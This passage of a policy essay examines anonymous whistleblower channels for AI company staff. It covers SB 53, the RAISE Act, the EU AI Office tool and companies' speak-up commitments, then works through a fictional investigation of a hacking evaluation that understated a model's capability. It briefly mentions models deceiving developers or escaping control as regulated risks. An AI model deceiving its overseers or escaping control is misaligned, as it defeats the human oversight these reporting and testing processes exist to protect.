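Readers could assess most of the letter without knowing who the six unnamed signers were. They could compare its claims about confidentiality agreements with actual contracts and question the seven named signers. They couldn't tell whether these six had worked on safety or seen any test results, but this hardly mattered, because the letter didn't dispute a particular test. If the six had written that OpenAI tested a certain model badly, readers would have needed to know what they had seen and why they thought the testing was inadequate.

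A 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the letter at the start of its discussion of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The governor then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called whistleblower protections a key tool for making AI companies more transparent.

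### California's required channel

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a "large frontier developer" to give certain employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, named OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. That was almost a year ago, and other companies may have met them since.

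The law sets three main rules for the channel:

- Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.
- The company must update the person who reported every month on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

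To send monthly updates to a reporter it can't identify, a company needs a place where that person can check for messages, such as an online inbox, so a box for unsigned letters isn't enough. The law doesn't require the company to give the reporter a way to answer questions. But an inbox that delivers updates can usually carry questions and answers too, so companies have little reason not to build a two-way channel.

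Reporters who get regular updates might also be more likely to come back than those on ordinary hotlines, who may not know when to expect a message. It is too early to tell whether a monthly schedule helps.

Because the first update isn't due for a month, a company that receives an engineer's report of a weak test two weeks before a model's release can wait until two weeks after the release to respond and still comply. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and no standard for what investigators must know about AI. LawAI points out that it also doesn't define a "reasonable" internal process. A company could apparently let its own lawyers run the channel, or even an executive whom a report might concern.

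### Which concerns the California law covers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

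Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and can be fined for not following it. An engineer might discover that a team tested an older version of a model. If the company promised in its framework to test the version that goes on sale, it may have broken the law. An investigator can compare the framework with the test log without knowing who reported the problem.

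The engineer who thinks the test conversations were too short would find SB 53's reporting channel harder to use, because the company has probably followed its framework unless the framework specifies a length. The engineer could still claim that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, but may believe only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. SB 53 therefore works better for the concern investigators can check on their own than for the one that depends on the engineer's reasoning.

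LawAI notes that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but the same section protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" their claim. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no retaliation claim under that section. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who made a report.

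Once an employee who qualifies for protection shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. But if the report was anonymous, the employee first has to persuade the court that the company knew or guessed who wrote it. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's transparency rules, though the employee can also sue.

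Contractors have less protection than employees. Amendments to SB 53 removed them from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. LawAI says AI companies often use contractors to evaluate models and look for ways to make them misbehave, so this is a serious gap for safety testing.

The quarterly reports to officers and directors should make it harder for a company to suppress a concern, but they may also expose the person who raised it. A purely technical objection accuses nobody of wrongdoing, so the rule that keeps these reports from accused officers wouldn't apply. The officer in charge of the disputed test could read the objection, recognize an argument from last month's meeting, and identify the author. The law has no provision on whether a company may share a summary instead of the full text.

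Employees can also report to California's attorney general, but LawAI finds that the law doesn't require anonymity or confidentiality for those reports. So the law guarantees anonymity only in the channel that the employer runs. Pilots, by contrast, can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with combined, anonymized information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. These annual reports could give outsiders their first official figures on employee reports. Companies don't have to publish anything similar about their internal channels.

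### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has much the same rules on safety frameworks as SB 53, but no provisions on anonymous reports from employees or retaliation against them. The bill originally included whistleblower protections, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

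The omission matters more for reporting than for retaliation. LawAI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader than California's, because it covers contractors and protects reports of danger to the public even when nobody has broken the law.

Under the RAISE Act, members of the public, presumably including employees, can report a "critical safety incident" to a new state office. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's, and it doesn't have to reply. A critical safety incident is usually something that has already caused harm. The term also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it doesn't cover a weak test.

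The EU's channel is the closest of the three to what the letter's signers wanted. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened it in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously, attach documents, follow their report's progress in a secure inbox and answer questions without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) notes that the channel is open to contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees.

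Three staff members receive all reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) by AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. They promise to confirm receipt within seven days and to report on the outcome within three months, or six at most. People outside the EU can use the channel, but they don't get the EU's protection from retaliation. AIWI expected that protection to begin in August 2026 for reports about breaches of the AI Act.

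AIWI advised on the tool's policies, so it isn't a fully independent judge. But it acknowledges that it can't verify the protections in practice and that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The developer | A state office | The EU AI Office |
| What it can be about | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Breaches of the AI Act and other dangers to rights, health or public trust |
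| Anonymous reports | Required | Not mentioned | Accepted |
| Updates to the reporter | Every month | Not mentioned | Outcome within three to six months |
| Reporter can answer questions | Not required | Not mentioned | Yes |

The AI Office also runs a tool for complaints about breaches of the AI Act, but it doesn't accept anonymous submissions. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains that the office needs contact details to assess and handle complaints properly. CHIRP refuses anonymous reports for a similar reason. For insiders, the AI Office evidently considers a secure inbox a good enough substitute for contact details, but it will be one only if the insiders keep checking it.

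Unlike California's internal channel, the EU tool sends concerns to a regulator with legal powers over the company. An engineer who doesn't trust their manager may prefer that. But the regulator will know less about the model than the company, and an answer after three months may come too late to affect a launch.

### What the companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of companies' own commitments. It scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture", meaning how well the company lets employees report problems and protects those who do. The table covers five leading developers.

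| Company | Speak-up score | What the framework commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports to a senior safety official, and a policy against retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who tell the government about imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise not to retaliate |
| Google DeepMind | Apparently 10% or less | No commitment mentioned |
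| Meta | Apparently 10% or less | No commitment mentioned |

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft scored 75%. Both let employees report anonymously. Stelling and colleagues write that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, but they give five companies scores above 10%, which leaves only seven. One of these figures must be wrong, so the scores for Google DeepMind and Meta are approximate.

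Even the best scores are little evidence of whether a company could settle an anonymous technical concern. Stelling and colleagues credit companies for letting people report concerns and for protecting those who do, which mainly affects willingness to report. In discussing speak-up culture, they don't mention any commitment to exchange messages with an anonymous reporter or to publish what happened to reported concerns.

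Under Anthropic's commitment, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its safety framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. An engineer who thinks a test met the framework's rules but was still too weak is not reporting a breach. The officer also approves decisions to train or release models, so a complaint about a test might go to the person who approved a release based on that test. Anthropic promises a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board, but an objection to a test may not count as a report about conduct.

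OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangers and advises the company's leaders. Such a group could probably judge a technical objection much better than a general compliance office. But Stelling and colleagues don't describe OpenAI's group as a channel for employees' anonymous concerns, and the company's leaders can make decisions without it.

OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its safety tests for major releases. If it published the length of the test conversations, outside researchers could object to that length under their own names and without an insider's help, much as scientists use PubPeer to debate published papers.

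These scores measure published promises, not what companies do. A company may have a good anonymous hotline that it describes only in its staff handbook. OpenAI, for example, scored low but was also the one company that LawAI identified as subject to SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel. If it complies, its employees have a stronger right to report anonymously than its score suggests.

Frameworks also change quickly. While Stelling and colleagues were working, xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs and weakened some commitments, though not the ones about speaking up. Anthropic published a third version of its own during the same period. According to LawAI, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. That might discourage a company from quietly dropping a promise about anonymous reports, but the company could still drop it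 openly.

### What employees say

There is very little good evidence on whether employees know about these channels or trust them. AIWI surveyed people at leading AI companies in 2025 and says they urgently need a dedicated place to raise concerns. Its announcement quotes two respondents but omits how many people answered and how AIWI recruited them. People who answer a whistleblowing organization's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the result can't be generalized to AI staff as a whole.

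The two quotations are still useful because they raise concerns other than anonymity. One person wanted to be certain they were authorized to share information through the channel, and the other wanted reporting to become routine. If many employees fear breaking a confidentiality agreement, anonymity solves only part of the problem, since an anonymous disclosure can still be a breach. A company could reduce that fear by stating in writing what employees may share and with whom.

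A better survey would ask a random sample of staff at several companies whether they know how to report a concern, whether they would give their name, and whether they think anyone would act on it. Someone other than their employer would need to run the survey, because otherwise the people who trust the company least would be the least likely to answer honestly.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

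Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for lessons in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, before the current generation of AI companies, and nearly three quarters took place in the United States.

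Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) were known to have sought anonymity, but this doesn't show that few people want it. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure partly to their choice of famous cases, because people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

That effect can be strong. Suppose half of all whistleblowers seek anonymity, close to the share of anonymous reports at NAVEX's median customer, but those who give their names are six and a half times as likely to appear on a list of notable cases. Then only 13% of the people on the list will have sought anonymity.

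Beri and Baker also suggest that stress kept some whistleblowers from thinking clearly about anonymity. This explanation is less convincing because, although many were under stress, fear could just as easily make a person want to hide their identity more.

All four who sought anonymity went to journalists or WikiLeaks, not to an internal channel. One was the source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of records from a law firm. The records could show what the firm had done even if no one knew who had leaked them. Another, Thomas Tamm, was a confidential source rather than an anonymous one, because the reporters who protected him knew who he was. Two of the four later lost their anonymity.

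The findings about fear may apply better to AI companies, although they come from the same selective sample. At least 57% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43%, and doubt that anyone would act discouraged at least 40%. The true shares could be much higher, because the sources often lacked information about what had discouraged people. If doubt is nearly as common as fear, a company that offers anonymity but rarely acts on reports has addressed only one of the two obstacles. Krügel and Uhl's experiment suggests the same.

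Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Famous cases probably exaggerate this shift, since a concern that a company settles internally rarely makes the news. However, Beri and Baker note that another study without this bias found the same tendency. If a company can't settle an anonymous concern, the person who raised it may therefore go to a regulator or a journalist.

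Beri and Baker recommend that a future government office for AI whistleblowers accept anonymous reports through a website or a lawyer. A lawyer might suit technical concerns better because, like the NRC's surrogates, the lawyer knows who wrote the report and can keep passing questions to that person.

They also stress that such an office would need enough staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year. They cite one estimate that it had only 30 to 50 people to sort through them, or at least 500 tips per person. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but each technical concern could take much longer to assess.

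### How technical detail identifies its author

Withholding a reporter's name protects them only if many other people could have written the same report. Each detail about a test reduces the number of people who could have written it.

Details that look harmless separately can identify someone when they appear together. Suppose 30 people work on a model's safety tests. Five of them know how long the test conversations were, and eight saw an earlier model misbehave after 40 exchanges. If the two groups overlap only by chance, about one person belongs to both (5 × 8 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.3), so a report that mentions both facts effectively identifies the person who wrote it.

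A manager may recognize who wrote an anonymous report if that person has already made the same argument in a meeting. Computer records can also narrow the search, for example by showing who opened the test results that week.

Restricting who may use a reporting channel can make anonymous reporters easier to identify. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify many of them, especially if the channel is limited to the employees SB 53 specifically covers, who are those responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Suppose 30 people heard over lunch that a team had tested the wrong version of a model, but only six of them have access to the channel. An anonymous report about the test would have six possible authors, compared with 30 if the channel were open to all staff.

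Sharing test results more widely also makes an anonymous reporter harder to identify. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic commits to sharing summaries of its evaluations with staff, and OpenAI employees can ask for summaries of test results. If hundreds of people have read how a test was done, any of them could have noticed a flaw in it. This works better when a company sends the summary to everyone, because a list of the people who asked for it would narrow down who could have made the report.

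Sharing summaries widely protects the engineer who spots the wrong version better than the one who objects to the short conversations. The first engineer can simply report that the version in the test log doesn't match the one going on sale, which anyone with access to the log could have noticed. The second has to give reasons, and the most persuasive one may be something that only they and a few colleagues saw.

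## Handling an anonymous technical concern: a worked example

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model in 30 days. Its safety team has tested whether the model can break into computer systems, and it solved 12 of 100 practice tasks. The company's safety framework requires extra safeguards before release if the model scores 40% or more. The compliance office then receives an unsigned report: "The hacking test makes the model look weaker than it is. The testers gave it too few attempts and poor tools."

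The case and its numbers are fictional. Most of the steps below come from published guidance for investigators, but that guidance was written for nuclear plants, public bodies and a police department, so applying it to a model test is a matter of judgment.

### Receiving the report

The safety lead approved the test, so someone else should run the inquiry. The NRC takes a similar precaution in *Management of Allegations* (2024), its rules for handling concerns from plant workers and the public. Staff generally don't ask a plant's owner for information if the allegation is against the people who would receive the request.

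Anonymity does not justify a less thorough review. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*, the agency carries out the same type of review with or without a name, although it prefers to have contact details. The NSW Ombudsman's *Dealing with anonymous and de-identified voluntary PIDs* (2026), Australian guidance on public interest disclosures, tells agencies not to assume that an anonymous reporter is lying and not to investigate who the reporter is.

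The NSW Ombudsman wants agencies to assess who is at risk, including people whom colleagues might wrongly suspect. At this company, 40 people have read a summary of the test, and one of them, an engineer, argued for better tools at a meeting last month. Colleagues will probably suspect that engineer of writing the report, so the company should watch for retaliation against the engineer whether or not the suspicion is correct.

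### Splitting the report into claims

The NRC evaluates each concern in an allegation separately and doesn't close the allegation until it has closed every concern. The two sentences about the hacking test contain or imply four claims.

| Claim | What can settle it | What only the author may know |
|---|---|---|
| The testers allowed few attempts and used basic tools | Test logs | Which run the author means, if there were several |
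| These settings broke the company's rules | The rules and the logs | An instruction that nobody wrote down |
| Better settings would raise the score | A rerun | Which tools the author has in mind |
| The difference matters for release | The framework and an independent expert | A reason to think the rerun still understates the model |

The investigator settles the claim about settings within an hour by checking the logs. The model had one attempt at each task and could use only a basic command line.

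To decide whether this broke a rule, investigators have to find the rules that apply. The US Commerce Department inspector general's *Guide to Conducting Administrative Inquiries* (2021) says a thorough inquiry includes researching the applicable standards and applying the findings to them. Here, nobody broke a rule, because the company requires a standard set of tools, which the team used, and lets the team decide the number of attempts.

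An investigator looking for misconduct might close the case at this point, even though nobody has checked whether the score is too low. Under the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, an ethics hotline report that uncovers a significant safety concern can close as "substantiated" even if the investigation clears the employee of wrongdoing.

### Rerunning the test

Scores from one attempt and from ten measure different things, and more attempts can raise a score a lot without any change in the model. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

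The investigators choose ten attempts and a larger set of tools, and write both down before they start. Otherwise they could keep changing the settings until they got a score they liked. They also test each change separately on the same 100 tasks.

| Settings | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original tools | 12 of 100 | 7% to 20% |
| Ten attempts, original tools | 18 of 100 | 12% to 27% |
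| One attempt, better tools | 21 of 100 | 14% to 30% |
| Ten attempts, better tools | 31 of 100 | 23% to 41% |

With both changes, the model solves 21 tasks that it had failed and fails two that it had solved. The gain is 19 percentage points, with an interval of about 10 to 28, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The author was right that the settings lowered the score. The rerun can't show whether the attempts or the tools mattered more, because chance could easily produce the difference between 18 and 21.

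The score of 31% is below the framework's threshold of 40%, although the interval just reaches it. If the model solved 31% of the tasks in a larger test of 400, the interval would shrink to about 27% to 36%, entirely below the threshold. When a plant owner checks a sample in response to an allegation, the NRC expects the owner to explain why the sample was large enough, and NRC staff then verify parts of the answer themselves. The company could likewise have someone outside the original team check the rerun.

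But testing more tasks can't show whether the tools were good enough. The author complained of "poor tools" without naming better ones, so the investigators had to guess. **The question that remains open is how much higher the score would go with the tools the author had in mind.**

Suppose the author was thinking of an in-house debugging tool, which lets a model watch a program while it runs. Ten of the 40 people who read the test summary know about the tool, and four of them saw it greatly improve an earlier model's results. If the investigators used it, the new model would solve 44 tasks (an interval of 35% to 54%) and would need the extra safeguards.

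An independent expert would still have to judge whether an attacker could realistically make ten attempts. An attacker can often try again, but each failure may set off an alarm. The expert can make this judgment without the author's help.

The rerun can also expose the author, because the test team will wonder why it is happening. The NRC normally writes up inspections without revealing that an allegation prompted them. A company could do something similar by rerunning a few other tests at the same time.

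### When nobody can reach the author

If the report arrived as an unsigned letter, the investigators can't ask which debugging tools the author meant, why those tools would help, or whether the rerun answered the objection.

The NSW Ombudsman calls a report "anonymous" only when the agency has no practical way to contact the person who made it. Under this definition, even a signed letter can be anonymous, while an unnamed person who can exchange messages with the agency is "de-identified". Basing the definition on contact rather than names makes sense for an investigator who needs an answer.

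It also advises agencies to tell people who can't be contacted later to include everything they know, along with possible witnesses and documents. That would be risky for this author, because describing the earlier model's results would reduce the number of possible authors from 40 to four. Naming the debugging tool without saying how they know it works would leave ten.

Naming only the tool would be enough here, because the investigators can try it themselves. JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* observes that anonymous reports almost always make investigations harder, but it makes a similar exception for information that is easy to get elsewhere. A company could tell employees who are afraid to explain their reasons to propose a test that would show whether they are right. This advice is based on reasoning, and it works only when the test is easy to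 run.

If the letter doesn't name the tool, the company can still ask other people. The NRC very occasionally announces that an allegation prompted an inspection, so that other employees can come forward with information, but it discusses this with the reporter first. An AI developer that can't reach the letter's author could ask everyone who has worked on hacking tests which tools they would add, without mentioning the report. Any of the ten people who know about the debugging tool could then suggest it.

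### An expert who argues the author's side

The company could also appoint an expert to argue for the absent author. There is a partial precedent at the NRC, where the panel that reviews an employee's dissent normally includes one member from the employee's list of suggestions. The further step of assigning someone to argue the author's case is based on reasoning alone.

The expert would receive the report, the logs and access to the model, with instructions not to look for the author. They would write the strongest version of the objection and choose the settings for the rerun before anyone saw a result. Later they would challenge the draft conclusion. For example, if the test team replied that ten attempts would set off alarms, the expert might point out that an attacker can practice on a copy of the target system first.

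They would also search the records of earlier tests, where they might find the results from the debugging tool. If the four people who saw those results were watching an informal trial that nobody recorded, they would find nothing, and even an expert who could reconstruct the author's argument could not reconstruct the results.

The expert may also make a different objection from the author's. If the company refutes the expert's objection, the author's may still be correct. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) addresses a related problem at sites with one reactor running and another under construction. If staff realize that a concern about one reactor could also affect the other, they generally don't attribute that idea to the person who reported the concern. The expert's arguments likewise need to be labeled as the expert's.

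### Asking questions in batches

Now suppose the report came through a two-way anonymous channel. The Virginia Office of the State Inspector General's *Hotline Policies and Procedures Manual* (2023) describes a telephone version. Staff ask an anonymous caller to call back in a few weeks. The investigating auditor sends staff any questions, and they store them under the case number until the caller returns.

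Storing questions like this encourages investigators to ask everything at once, which also improves their chance of getting answers. In the earlier example, putting all three questions in one message would raise the chance of getting every answer from a fifth to nearly a third, because the author would need to return only once.

The drawback is that investigators have to think of follow-up questions before they have heard the first answer. They should also avoid questions that invite a bare yes or no. DOC OIG gives the example of an official who accepted such answers without asking for explanations. In the hacking case, a good first message would restate the four claims as the investigators understand them and then ask:

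- Which tools should we try first, and what settings do they need?
- How many attempts would be enough, and why?
- If the score stays below 40% with those tools, would you still object?
- Is there anything in your answers that we should keep from the test team?

The question about staying below 40% is especially useful because the answer may let the investigators settle the case even if the author never returns after giving it. If the author says a low score with the debugging tool would satisfy them, the company knows what result would answer the objection.

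If the author names the tool, the number of possible authors falls from 40 to ten. If they also explain where they saw it work, it falls to four, so the message should tell them they can leave this out. The timing of a reply can also help identify them. Virginia Office of the State Inspector General staff warn that the time and date of a call can be a clue to the caller's identity, so the system should hide exact log-in times from the investigators.

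A wait of a few weeks would leave this company time for only one exchange before release. Even California's monthly updates would be too slow. The company could ask the author to check for questions after two days, and have the questions ready by then.

Investigators also need to confirm that a person who makes contact again is the report's author. When an anonymous caller contacts the NRC again, it asks for a code agreed on earlier or a detail that only the original caller would know. A password serves the same purpose on a website. The experiment with two-way messages suggests that replying might also make the author more believable, but here the investigators mainly need the name of the tool.

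### Telling one person

Someone who reports anonymously can later give their name to one trusted person. The report is then confidential rather than anonymous, and U4 notes that the recipient must ask for consent before sharing the name. In City of Edinburgh Council's *Whistleblowing investigation guide*, an employee can make what the council calls a "semi anonymous" report by giving their name to an outside company, Safecall, and asking it to withhold the name from the council.

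In the hacking case, the best recipient would probably be someone who understands model tests but works outside the team. The author could tell them about both the debugging tool and the earlier results. The recipient would pass on only the name of the tool, and could add that the author has good reason to expect it to help, so everyone else would still have ten possible authors to consider.

The recipient can also relay questions as they come up. If the debugging tool fails to start, the investigators can ask that afternoon how to fix it, without waiting for an unnamed author to log in. But the recipient may have to refuse some questions. If the investigators ask whether the author saw the tool used with an earlier model, a yes would narrow the possible authors to four people.

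The person who wrote the report must be the one who decides whether to give a name. When a caller is reluctant, NRC staff try to understand why and explain how the agency protects identities, and they may offer a written confidentiality agreement. They also explain the limits of that protection, which include court orders and urgent safety dangers. If the caller still refuses to provide relevant information and the agency has their contact details, it may consider a subpoena, an order to provide information. An AI developer can't issue a subpoena, but it could discipline an employee who refuses to cooperate, so it should promise in advance not to.

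Warnings about these limits can frighten people off. Transparency International recommends honest warnings in terms that don't deter reporting. That could mean telling the person who wrote the hacking report that a court might order the recipient to reveal their name, and how the company would respond.

### A signed report

If the author signs the report, an investigator can talk to them the same day and invite them to watch the rerun. The author might notice a problem nobody had thought to ask about. Suppose the rerun stops each attempt after ten minutes, which is too short for the debugging tool. With a longer limit, the model solves 47 tasks instead of 44.

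Those three extra tasks don't change the decision about safeguards, so a signed report would achieve little more here than a confidential one. In another case, the time limit could determine whether the result is a pass or a fail.

All the investigators now know who the author is, and the test team can probably guess. The company can still limit who else learns the name. The NRC, for example, removes names from documents where practical before giving them to the staff who evaluate a concern, and shares a name internally only with people who need it.

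| | One-way anonymous | Two-way anonymous | Confidential | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions lost | All | Most follow-ups, or all if the author never returns | Those whose answers would expose the author | Few |
| What investigators learn | "Poor tools" | The tool's name, if the author returns | The tool's name and how to run it | The tool's name, the earlier results and the time-limit problem |
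| Score in the rerun | 31% | 44%, or 31% without a reply | 44% | 47% |
| Who could identify the author | Nobody for certain; 40 possible authors | Nobody for certain; ten possible authors, or four with an explanation | One person knows; ten possible authors to everyone else | Every investigator |
| Does the model need safeguards? | Unresolved | Yes, or unresolved without a reply | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that the unsigned letter doesn't name the tool and that nobody else suggests it. If the letter did name the tool, or someone else suggested it, one-way reporting would work about as well as the two-way channel. A careful first report may therefore matter as much to the person reporting as the choice of channel.

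### Closing the case as unresolved

Suppose the report was an unsigned letter and the investigators never hear about the debugging tool. They have confirmed that the settings were weak and the score was too low. They have found no broken rule, and they still don't know whether the model needs safeguards.

"Unsubstantiated" would be a poor label for that last question, because it could mean either that the author was wrong or that nobody could tell. Police forces make this distinction too. In the City of Spokane's *Disposition of Personnel Complaints*, "unfounded" means the alleged act didn't happen or didn't involve the department, while "not sustained" means there was too little evidence either way. The Virginia Office of the State Inspector General similarly lists "inconclusive" separately from "unsubstantiated".

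When the facts in a technical concern are true but don't amount to a safety problem or a broken rule, NRC staff acknowledge what the reporter got right and explain why they didn't substantiate the concern. If the debugging tool had left the score at 31%, the company could have closed the case in much the same way.

An "unresolved" label is more useful if the record explains what would settle the question. When an anonymous concern is too vague for the NRC to pursue, the agency's manual requires a closing memo that lists the extra detail staff would need. For the hacking test, the company could write, "We would reopen this case if anyone identified tools likely to raise the score above 31%." Staff at Virginia's Office of the State Inspector General can also reopen a closed case when they receive new and relevant information.

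An NRC memo about an anonymous concern goes into a file that the reporter probably never sees. The company should instead post a summary where everyone who works on tests can read it, after removing details that could identify the reporter. With a two-way channel, it could send the reporter a draft at least a week before release. The watchdog group POGO argues in its *Letter to NRC's Lisamarie Jarriel* that a closing letter lets the reporter point out important information that investigators missed. In this case, the reporter could reply that the investigators didn't try the debugging tool.

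Fraud hotlines often tell people who report concerns much less. Staff at Virginia's Office of the State Inspector General normally tell a caller only whether a case is open or finished, partly because an unproven accusation can damage someone's reputation. The hacking report contains no accusation of dishonesty, so the company has less reason for secrecy.

A separate category also improves the company's records, because cases closed for lack of information no longer count in the usual substantiation rate. But managers could use the category to shelve inconvenient reports, so each unresolved claim needs a named person responsible for it and a review date.

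Whatever the label, the company must still decide what to do on day 30. It could add the safeguards anyway, or delay the release while an expert looks for better tools. If it releases the model without doing either, it accepts the risk that the true score is above 40%, and the executive who approves the release should record why.
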